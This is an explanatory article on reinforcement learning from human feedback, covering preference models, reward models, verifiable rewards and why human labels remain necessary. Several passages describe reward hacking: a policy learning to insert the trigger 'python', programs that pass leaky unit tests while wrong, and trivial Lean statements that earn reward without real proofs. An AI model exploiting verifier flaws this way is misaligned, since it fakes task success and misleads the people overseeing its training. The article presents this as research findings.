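# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback still needs human labels

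## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgments of its output. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever was rewarded more. Usually a programmer writes the rule that assigns the reward, such as the score in a video game. RLHF is for tasks where nobody knows how to write that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to work from 2011, a decade before the name appeared. That work was on learning from preferences, meaning statements that one piece of behaviour is better than another.

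The method first drew wide attention through games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied RLHF to language models that summarized Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to general requests. The 2022 work produced InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models. People preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

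### From a choice to a score

Reinforcement learning starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers that people wrote. For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning. The model's policy before reinforcement learning begins is the reference policy.

A single prompt is enough to follow the procedure. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take theirs from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The person chose the second. (In PRISM the two responses came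 from two different models. In the standard procedure the reference policy produces both.)

That choice is one human label, a recorded judgment of a model's output. It holds very little information, because it doesn't show how much better the second response was, or whether the person liked the correct name, the extra detail or the note of caution. The chosen response may even be wrong, since it only had to be better than the other one. Researchers accept these limits because people find comparisons manageable. Christiano and colleagues found that their labellers compared two clips much more consistently than they scored individual clips, and comparing two answers is also easier than writing an ideal one.

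To get from choices to numbers, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a true reward r*(x, y), a number that nobody observes, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r*(x, A) − r*(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

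The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points estimates how often the stronger one wins.

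The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response would change no prediction. A reward of 5 therefore means nothing by itself, as Lambert explains in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The size of the difference depends on how much people agree. It must be large if nearly everyone picks Ramaphosa over Zuma, and close to zero if people split evenly.

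Labellers also disagree for other reasons. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and some of the disagreements must have been slips or differences of taste. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that 10% of choices are random, because people still make mistakes when one option is plainly better. Differences of taste are harder to account for because the basic model assumes that all labellers share a single scale of reward. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between labellers can bias the result. Bradley-Terry is therefore best treated as a workable approximation of how people choose.

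The next step is to fit a reward model, a second neural network that predicts the true reward. Engineers usually take a copy of the language model, remove the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, and put in a layer that produces a single number. For each labelled pair, the network scores both responses. Training then adjusts it to reduce the quantity

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

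where r is the reward model's score. Suppose the network gives the Ramaphosa answer a 2 and the Zuma answer a 0. The loss is then about 0.13, and little needs to change. With the scores the other way round, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is much bigger. One pair teaches the network next to nothing about what people want in general, which is why the fitting runs over a great many. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

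The number of labels a project has used depends a little on what one counts. Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so their 33,000 training prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before they dropped ties. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so 36 of them provide much less information than 36 pairs from different prompts. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

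### Training against the reward model

From this point, the policy receives a prompt and produces a response, the reward model scores it in place of a person, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Early systems mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps.

Pursuing the score alone would be risky, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment and the policy could drift towards responses unlike any that a person has seen. The training objective therefore includes a charge for drifting. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

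E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the response that the policy π gives to it, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the reference policy. E stands for the average over prompts and responses, so the first term is the policy's average score. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over responses produced by the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. The second term is the KL penalty, and the weight β sets its size per unit of divergence.

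Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from producing only one kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

A simplified version of the South African example shows the trade-off between reward and penalty. Suppose that only the two responses exist, that the reference policy gives each half the time, that the reward model scores them 2 and 0, and that β is 1. The reference policy gets an average reward of 1 with no penalty, for a total of 1. A policy that always answers "Ramaphosa" gets a reward of 2 with a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 1.31. The best policy gives the better answer 88% of the time and gets an average reward of 1.76 with a penalty of 0.33, for a total of 1.43.

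The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β makes the policy follow the scores more closely. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. At that value, a gap of 2 between two scores would multiply the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by e^100, which in effect eliminates the other response. A training run of limited length may not get that far, but the formula shows how heavily the procedure can depend on the reward model ranking responses correctly.

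In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Their method (DPO) can therefore fit the policy directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model. It uses the same human labels, which are pairs of responses with one marked as better.

### Responses generated and labels requested

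A separate reward model saves a great deal of human work because people don't have to judge every response used to train the policy. Their judgments of some responses are used to fit the reward model, which then scores others that no person reads. In early experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of what their systems did, and estimated that learning a reward cut the need for human interaction by a factor of roughly 1,000. They used about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play to teach a system to keep level with other cars in the driving game Enduro.

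InstructGPT's saving in human labels came mainly from using one reward model for several training runs. Its labellers ranked somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000 responses, going by the numbers above, and a single run of reinforcement learning used 256,000. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes, in two variants each, against the same reward model. It therefore scored more than 1.5 million responses over at least six runs, on prompts that carried no human labels. Each further run added computing costs but no labelling costs.

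In more recent work the two counts are separate by design. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, generated sixteen responses to each prompt and requested a comparison of only two of them. They then generated sixteen responses to each of an equal number of new prompts and requested no comparisons at all. That comes to 32 responses for every comparison. (A larger reward model, itself trained on human feedback, made the choices in place of people.)

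The cost of a label has also changed. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, and the team estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Comparing two long answers to a difficult question takes more time and skill. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 for preference data as fairly small.

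### Labels collected once or throughout training

Projects also differ in when they collect human labels. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines offline RLHF as the setting where only a dataset collected beforehand is available. In online RLHF, people supply more labels during training. The timing affects which responses people see. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that when the dataset is fixed, the fitted reward model has no influence on the data. The labels describe the reference policy's responses, even if the trained policy later produces very different ones.

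*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the online version as a loop that takes one prompt at a time. The current policy produces two responses to a new prompt, and a person picks one. The reward model is then refitted to all the choices collected so far, the policy trains against the new scores, and the updated policy produces the next pair. After enough rounds, people may be judging responses that the reference policy would hardly ever have produced.

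Retraining a large model after every label is impractical, so most projects work in batches. In the periodic scheme that Asghari and colleagues tested, both models train afresh on all the data so far after each batch of 25,600 comparisons, and the new policy generates the responses for the next batch. Commercial labels also arrive in batches. According to Lambert, a typical contract delivers data weekly for about six weeks, and Meta collected the preference data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude among the systems in which repeated rounds have proved effective.

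Papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently, which can mislead readers. Stiennon and colleagues alternated large batches of labels with retraining and called this the offline setting, though by the definitions above it is closer to the periodic scheme. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) applies "online" to any method that trains on fresh responses from the current policy, even if no person judges them. By that definition, ordinary RLHF is online even though its labels are collected only once. The distinction that matters for counting human labels is whether people keep judging responses as the policy changes.

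*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that most published comparisons favour the repeated rounds. It seems a little odd to keep asking people for judgments, since a fitted reward model can score any response to any prompt, including the millions that no person will ever read, and costs far less than a labeller.

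## Learning from a perfect reward signal

If the reward signal were perfect, there would be no reason to keep collecting human labels. A perfect reward signal is a procedure that returns the true reward r*(x, y) of any response y to any prompt x without asking a person. It must be correct for every response, including bizarre ones that nobody has ever read, and available whenever training requires a score, which can be millions of times. The true reward r* must also include everything people want from a response, so that the response with the highest reward is the one they want.

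With such a signal, training needs no human labels. Labels are used to estimate r*, and engineers who can compute r* can put it into the training objective in place of the reward model's score. A person comparing two responses would only give noisy evidence of a difference in reward that the procedure already computes exactly. People may still have written the procedure and the example answers used to train the reference policy, but they don't have to judge the model's responses. Training still has to find high-scoring responses and make the policy produce them, which can take a great deal of computation.

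### The best policy for a known reward

The formula for the best policy, given above without proof, takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, with x dropped from the notation, it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r*(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Solving for the reward gives r*(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. When this expression replaces the reward in the training objective, E[ r*(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

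β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is π = π*. The derivation works for any reward function, including a learned one with errors.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives the worst one the highest probability. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each result by their total of 2.15 gives the best policy.

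| Answer | True reward | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |

Because of the KL penalty, the best policy at β = 1 still gives answer B more often than answer C, although the signal shows beyond doubt that C is better. One of the penalty's two purposes was to keep the policy near the text the reward model was trained on, which is unnecessary when there is no reward model. Engineers with a perfect signal could therefore use a much smaller β. At β = 0.1, answer C gets more than 99.9% of the probability.

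Even with a perfect reward signal, the reference policy limits what training can achieve. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy can't change any response's probability by more than a factor of e^(R/β). In the example, R = 2, so that factor is about 7.4 at β = 1. A response that the reference policy gives once in a million tries would then appear at most about seven times in a million, however good it is.

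The formula also shows that a correct signal has to get the size of the differences between rewards right, as well as their order. Shrinking the rewards to 0, 0.01 and 0.02 keeps the order, but at β = 1 it makes the best policy almost identical to the reference policy.

### The cost of finding good responses

Z is easy to compute by hand when there are only three possible answers. But a 20-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could take about 10^94 forms. Nobody can add up that many possibilities, so the policy has to learn from samples.

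Theorists measure this kind of difficulty by sample complexity, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* defines as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. In RLHF, the expensive samples are human labels. When a computer can calculate the reward, a sample takes only computing time. The same monograph points out that a learner doesn't need to explore if it has a simulator that lets it try any action in any situation. This holds when the learner can work through all the actions. A perfect reward signal can score any text, but engineers still have to know which texts are worth submitting.

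Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count reward queries and sampled responses separately in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Their key quantity is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy. In the example above, it is 3.4 at β = 1 and 6.6 at β = 0.5. For a simple class of policies, they prove that in the worst case any algorithm must either query the reward for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows with the coefficient, up to a limit that depends partly on β.

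The proof uses a case in which a single hidden response has a high reward and the reference policy almost never produces it. An algorithm can search blindly through possible policies, or it can keep sampling from the reference policy until it finds the response. If the chance is one in a million, sampling takes about a million tries. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs few reward queries however poor the coverage is, but the number of samples it draws still grows with the coverage coefficient. Unlimited access to the reward therefore doesn't reduce the computation needed for the search.

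### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Training can also be slow when good responses are common, if their scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score. Reward variance is high when the responses the policy produces get clearly different scores. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of response pairs the model ranks in the right order, however far apart their scores are.

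"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. In the three-answer example, the reward variance under the reference policy is 0.45. Shrinking the rewards to 0, 0.01 and 0.02 leaves accuracy at 100% but makes the variance 10,000 times smaller, which makes the theorem's minimum training time about 22 times longer.

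To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. The team fitted five reward models to ArmoRM's preferences and made a sixth by compressing its scores without changing their order. On a common scale, the compressed version had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. One of the fitted models ranked only 66% of pairs from the initial policy correctly but had a variance of 0.630.

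The less accurate models raised the true reward significantly faster than the squeezed one. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a fitted model worked better than training directly on ArmoRM, whose variance was 0.256. The lead didn't last, because in long runs the true reward levelled off sooner with a fitted model and sometimes fell. Low variance is therefore a reason to use more computation with a perfect signal or to choose its scale carefully, but human labels wouldn't fix it. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by 10, and Razin and colleagues warn that artificially inflating rewards can cause other problems.

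### Games and verifiable rewards

The result of a board game comes closest to a perfect reward signal. A computer can use the rules of Go to determine who won any finished game, as many times as needed, and the program's only purpose is to win. A beginner who only played a champion would lose every game and learn almost nothing from the results. Against a copy of itself, a program wins about half the time, which gives the highest possible variance for a reward of 0 or 1. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this kind of self-play makes exploration easier in two-player games, and that in other settings a single rare success can be very hard to find. The result is no longer a complete signal when someone wants more than a win, such as a game that a child can learn from.

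Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the idea to language models. A program called a verifier checks each response and usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so nobody has to judge the model's output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, explains that the verifier can compare a final answer with an answer key, run the model's code against unit tests (checks that particular inputs produce the expected outputs), or submit a proof to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

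A common training algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It draws several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two responses out of eight pass, each passing response gets about 1.73 and each failing one gets about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every response gets zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

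RLVR became famous in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 models. R1-Zero, the version trained without example solutions, raised its score from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high school students, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The rewards came entirely from rules that checked answers and format. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because the policy might have learned to exploit their mistakes.

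A small experiment from November 2026 fits the definition even more closely. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. The rules cover only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each case and score the model's explanation against them. After 150 training steps, the average score on rules the model had not trained on rose from 0.731 to 0.871. In another run, the reward checked only whether the model had named the right decision. Nearly every response passed immediately, 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal, and the true score fell to 0.714.

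On hard problems, RLVR runs into the hidden-response problem that Foster and colleagues describe. *POPE* (2026) reports that even after long training on a set of difficult problems, a small model earned some reward on only about 6% of them. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes prompts on which every sampled response fails for many steps, until one succeeds and the prompt abruptly becomes solvable. RLVR may also widen a model's abilities less than its scores suggest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that RLVR often raises the share of problems solved on the first try without raising the share solved in a large number of tries. The formula for the best policy would predict roughly this result, since it only reweights responses that the reference policy could already give.

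### Where verifiers fall short

All these verifiers are available on demand, but they can be wrong or incomplete. Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. For example, a program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

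Reward errors do far more harm when the policy can learn to exploit them. In one experiment, a model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers had flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% under clean rewards. In another, a verifier wrongly rewarded responses containing the trigger "python", and the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. The policy can learn to write "python" every time, whereas the flipped rewards don't consistently favor any behavior it could learn.

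Unit tests tend to err in the opposite direction, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that the tests leave out. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 programming tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with a suite of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang examined the 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger suite rejected and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Even so, the models trained with the larger suite finished just 0.20 points ahead on unseen tasks, and faulty programs that earned a reward did not become more common during training. The runs were short and the models small, so the results are weak evidence about what a stronger model would learn to exploit.

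Writing good tests for realistic software is hard even with expert help. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and that flaws still remained. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests reject working code for departing from details the task never mentioned, and others pass incomplete fixes. A verifier's quality depends on this skilled human reviewing, although the reviews don't count as human labels in the sense used here, since the experts were judging tasks and tests.

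A computer proof checker is much harder to fool. If Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. The surrounding software has had bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one, since fixed, that made at least three proofs from an AI system appear to succeed without a proper check. The more lasting weakness is that the formal statement may not match what its author meant. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 with natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a careless translation can change a problem without any warning. The paper also reports automatic checks of five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them with a mechanical proof that something was wrong.

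*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of a textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version is faithful, and another is false because it doesn't exclude the empty set. A third is true but trivial, since it only requires each point to have some point at which the function is at least as high, and that can be the same point. A policy rewarded for proving the third version would earn full reward without proving the theorem.

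AI systems now write many of these translations, and they don't always catch their own mistakes. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) looked for problems with a single correct answer where Lean accepted proofs of two different answers, a sure sign of a bad translation. This happened for 1.8% of the problems when a leading model wrote the statements, and for 5.4% with openly available translation models. The test catches only some of the errors. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project in which three false statements survived several rounds of AI checking until a person found counterexamples. It recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

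DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its text was difficult to read and mixed languages because its rewards covered little besides the answer and the format. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered benchmark scores. For the final R1 model, it kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning but went back to preference-based reward models for helpfulness and safety.

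## Why open-ended tasks have no perfect reward

DeepSeek had no program that could check helpfulness. A perfect reward signal for advice, summaries or conversation would require a single true reward function, which engineers would have to write down or infer from people's choices. The argument that no such signal exists has three premises: nobody can write the function down, people's choices don't determine it, and people disagree about it. There is a reasonable objection to each premise.

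### Writing the reward down

Teachers mark open-ended work such as essays against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and engineers can use a rubric as a reward. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for long research reports. An AI judge scores a report from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the weighted average becomes the reward.

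Good rubrics are hard to get. Lv and colleagues argue that general rubrics miss what matters for a particular question, that AI-written ones may not match how people compare reports, and that expert-written ones take an expert's time for every new question. They instead trained a model to write the rubrics. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of reports on more than 5,000 questions, and Lv and colleagues rewarded the model when its rubric ranked the experts' choice higher. The rubrics therefore depend on human labels, and an AI judge still has to decide how well a report meets each criterion. The aim is to make each human judgment reusable, not to remove human work entirely.

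A rule that sounds sensible can also be wrong, such as the rule that an assistant should use what it knows about the person asking. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on a profile of the person and the other did not. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other one 41.9% of the time, and called the rest about equal. When the instructions encouraged personalising wherever possible, people preferred the personalised answer 34.6% of the time and the other one 49.3% of the time.

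The researchers then had a language model extract about a dozen criteria from people's choices, and fitted the criteria's weights to the same choices. The weighted criteria predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people whose choices were not used in the fitting, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without the criteria. Explicit criteria helped, but they came from human labels and still got more than a quarter of the clear cases wrong.

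No one has yet written a perfect reward function for advice or summaries, but that doesn't prove it can't be done. Programs can check a growing share of what people want.

### What choices leave open

If nobody can write the reward down, the obvious alternative is to infer it from choices. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant, which can vary from prompt to prompt. Adding c to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies both the numerator and the denominator Z in the formula for the best policy by e^(c/β), so the policy stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic, but it means that a score can't show whether an answer is good enough. For example, two equally dangerous pieces of medical advice would get equal scores,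 and those scores could be high.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that two other gaps in knowledge can leave the best policy undetermined. The numbers in their proofs fit a variant of the South African example in which a model is unsure who the president is. It can admit this, or it can guess and be right 61% of the time. In this variant, people prefer the right name to the admission 70% of the time, the admission to a wrong name 80% of the time, and the right name to a wrong one 90.3% of the time.

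With the logistic function, these percentages give rewards of 0.847 for the right name, 0 for the admission and −1.386 for a wrong name. A guess then earns −0.02 on average, so the model should admit that it doesn't know. But a different link function, meaning a different curve from reward differences to choice probabilities, fits the same percentages with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A guess now earns +0.005, so the model should guess. If nobody knows which curve is right, further comparisons of these three answers can't settle the matter. (The published proof has the 61% and 39% the other way round, which would make the admission better under both curves.)

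The mistake would matter little in this case, since the two curves differ on whether guessing is better only when the chance of guessing right is between 60% and 62%. That range is much wider if choices reveal only the order of the responses. Suppose everyone always prefers the right name to the admission and the admission to a wrong name. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices perfectly, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. Guessing earns more on average than the admission only if the chance of being right is above two thirds under the first set, but above one third under the second. The only information about how strongly people prefer one response to another comes from inconsistent choices, which look like a defect in the data.

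Wang and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy from comparisons if the link function is known and never becomes too flat. Most engineers assume the link function is the logistic curve, and with many responses they can check whether it fits the data. But a good fit wouldn't show that the level of agreement measures how much a difference matters. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will pick the one without it, so Bradley-Terry infers a large difference in reward even if the mistake hardly matters to anyone.

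A person's behaviour depends both on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions, including their biases and mistakes, so different wants can lead to the same choices. A labeller who always picks the longer answer may like detail, may want accuracy and mistake length for it, or might even want short answers and choose perversely. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation is compatible with any reward, given a suitable account of how the person chooses.

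Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such problems, doesn't help here. An explanation that reverses both what a person wants and how they pursue it predicts the same behaviour and is almost as simple. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that everything they do is exactly what they wanted. Ruling these out requires beliefs about what people want or what counts as a mistake. The paper calls these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them.

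People infer each other's wants every day and often agree about them, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share these assumptions. Engineers can also build such assumptions into a reward model. The Bradley-Terry model excludes the perverse labeller by assuming that labellers choose the better response more often. But it also treats every consistent tendency as a want, so if labellers habitually mistake length for accuracy, it rewards length. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture, but the proof that behaviour fits any reward doesn't depend on it.

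Labellers' choices may also depend on what they believe about the system. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a simulated self-driving car driving well and showed others one drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then chose between clips of faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. Those who had seen the crashes chose caution more often (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, from 138 of the 259 people recruited, so this is modest evidence. If the effect is real, a preference for the cautious clip may reflect doubt about the car's skill more than a liking for slow driving.

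### How far people agree

If people want different things, even a perfect way of measuring what each person wants would not produce a single reward. The experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues agreed with one another 71.4% of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT labellers did. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so researchers often report kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For the experts it is (71.4 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about 0.43. Their comparisons were hard because the team had kept only the two best reports for each question.

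Other recent studies found similar or lower agreement. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.33 among the five people who judged each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers and reached 0.47 on a related measure, after the researchers dropped a sixth person who agreed less with the others.

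These figures exaggerate the conflict between people. In the study of 120 pairs, 63% of the disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a side. When both people picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. People are also inconsistent in their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but if individuals are this inconsistent, that may also explain a fair amount of the disagreement between people.

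Even trained experts with clear instructions can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts on eight qualities. They had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute session to practise using it together. Reliability was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Ratings differed most for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least for those about attention deficit disorder.

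The psychiatrists' disagreements followed a pattern. One of the eight qualities they rated was how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI system. Of the responses that one psychiatrist gave a 4 out of 5 for this, another gave 96% a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a response earned high marks only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are defensible, and Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging the two ratings produces a standard that neither expert holds.

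Scores out of five overstate the problem for RLHF, because a rater's general strictness cancels out when the same person compares two responses. But these two psychiatrists would still tend to disagree when only one of the responses included the reminder. The study had just three raters, so it shows that experts can disagree on principle, but not how common this is.

Engineers could deal with disagreement by defining the true reward as the average of everyone's rewards. That would give the reward signal a definite target, but someone would have to decide whose rewards to include and how to weight them. Engineers could instead give each user a separate reward, but they would need to know about each user's preferences.

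### Whether unreliable labels still help

Collecting more labels helps when labellers' errors are random, but not when most of them make the same error. Suppose each labeller picks the better of two answers 70% of the time and otherwise errs at random. A majority vote of three labellers is right 78% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right 92% of the time. Now suppose that a confident but false answer fools 60% of people. A majority of 101 labellers would favour the false answer about 98% of the time, so the extra labels would make the shared error look more certain.

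Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested training on unreliable supervision in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. In most of their experiments, small language models stood in for fallible people. One small model wrote example answers for mathematics, database-query and general instruction tasks, and another picked the better of two responses. Such models' errors tend to be systematic, more like shared mistakes than random slips.

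A larger model trained on the faulty examples outperformed the small model that had written them. Further training with DPO on the unreliable comparisons added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. DPO did help on the mathematics problems when the comparisons were made using the correct answers. The KL penalty, whose strength is set by β, explains much of the difference. With correct comparisons, a small β worked best because it let the model change a lot. With unreliable ones, only a large β kept the model from learning the errors, but it also kept the model from correcting the faults it had picked up from the examples.

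Ye and colleagues used the same kind of unreliable comparison to decide whether a new model-written answer should replace each example answer, then retrained the model from scratch on the revised examples. This improved the results in all four tests. Replacing examples without any comparisons made the model worse, so even these unreliable comparisons contained useful information.

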